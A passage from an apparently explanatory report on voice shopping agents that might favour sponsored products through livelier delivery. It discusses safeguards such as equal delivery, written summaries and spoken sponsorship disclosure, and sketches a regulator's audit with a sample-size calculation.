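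| Audit with fixed words | Leschanowsky and colleagues' and Maxim and colleagues' experiments used this method | It can isolate delivery, but neither team tested a shop's working agent |

The most direct safeguard against a biased voice is to present every option with equal delivery, which doesn't depend on customers noticing anything. California's privacy regulations already apply a similar principle to choices about personal data, where the more private option must not be harder or slower to choose. An agent could describe all products with the same voice and speech settings. The designer would still need to measure the audio, since a neural speech system may make one sentence sound more enthusiastic than another without being instructed to. Equal delivery also doesn't correct for the order of the options or a biased choice of facts.

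Most voice products give users little control over delivery. Leschanowsky and colleagues mention Siri's speaking-rate slider as one of the few direct controls over speed. A slider could help someone who can't follow a fast voice, but if it speeds up or slows down every option equally, any bias in how the agent presents them remains. Letting customers choose a voice they like might make the agent more persuasive, if people trust attractive or familiar voices more. A setting that turns off changes of style within a conversation would be more useful than a large menu of voices.

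A written summary lets the customer reread the price and compare products before she pays. It could also restore some of the time for reflection that De Conca thinks a quick voice purchase removes. But Leschanowsky and colleagues cite research finding that switching from speech to a screen can increase mental effort and errors, and some customers have no screen or can't see one. De Conca suggests the agent state the essentials aloud, then mention a command such as "read the additional information". A written summary has to arrive before the purchase is complete, because a confirmation email afterwards can only help the customer undo her choice.

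Disclosure of sponsorship is worth requiring even if it doesn't make the voice less persuasive, because without it the customer couldn't tell from listening that there is a conflict of interest. The agent should give the disclosure at the same pace and volume as the recommendation. It should still deliver sponsored and unsponsored options in the same way.

### How an audit could work

If a regulator suspected that a shop's agent favoured sponsors, investigators could ask the agent about the same headphones on several hundred calls, some before and some after a sponsorship began, and compare the agent's pace, pitch and loudness. If the delivery changed with the sponsorship, they would then test whether the change affected what people chose.

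For that test, the investigators would use the agent's own words about the Lark, the imaginary sponsored pair, and a rival at a similar price. One group would hear about the Lark in the livelier voice and the rival in the plain voice. The other group would hear the same words, all in the plain voice. Half of each group would hear about the Lark first. The investigators should generate the audio from a fixed script, not with a live model. Everyone would pick a pair, and a few people chosen by lottery would receive their choice, so that the decision had some consequence.

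If 40% choose the Lark when both voices are plain, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

7.84 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.10² ≈ 384

The 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. The audit would therefore need about 390 people in each group, or 780 in total, and each person should make only one choice. If the two groups chose the Lark equally often, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still run from about −7 to +7 percentage points. The shop could then say that a 10-point effect was unlikely, but not that its voice had no effect. To detect a 5-point effect reliably, the audit would need about 1,530 people in each group.

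The regulator could also test whether a spoken disclosure removes the effect by adding two groups that are told aloud that the Lark's maker has paid for the recommendation and then hear the same recordings. This would require about 780 people in each of the four groups, or about 3,100 in total, because the regulator would have to compare the voice's effect with and without the disclosure.
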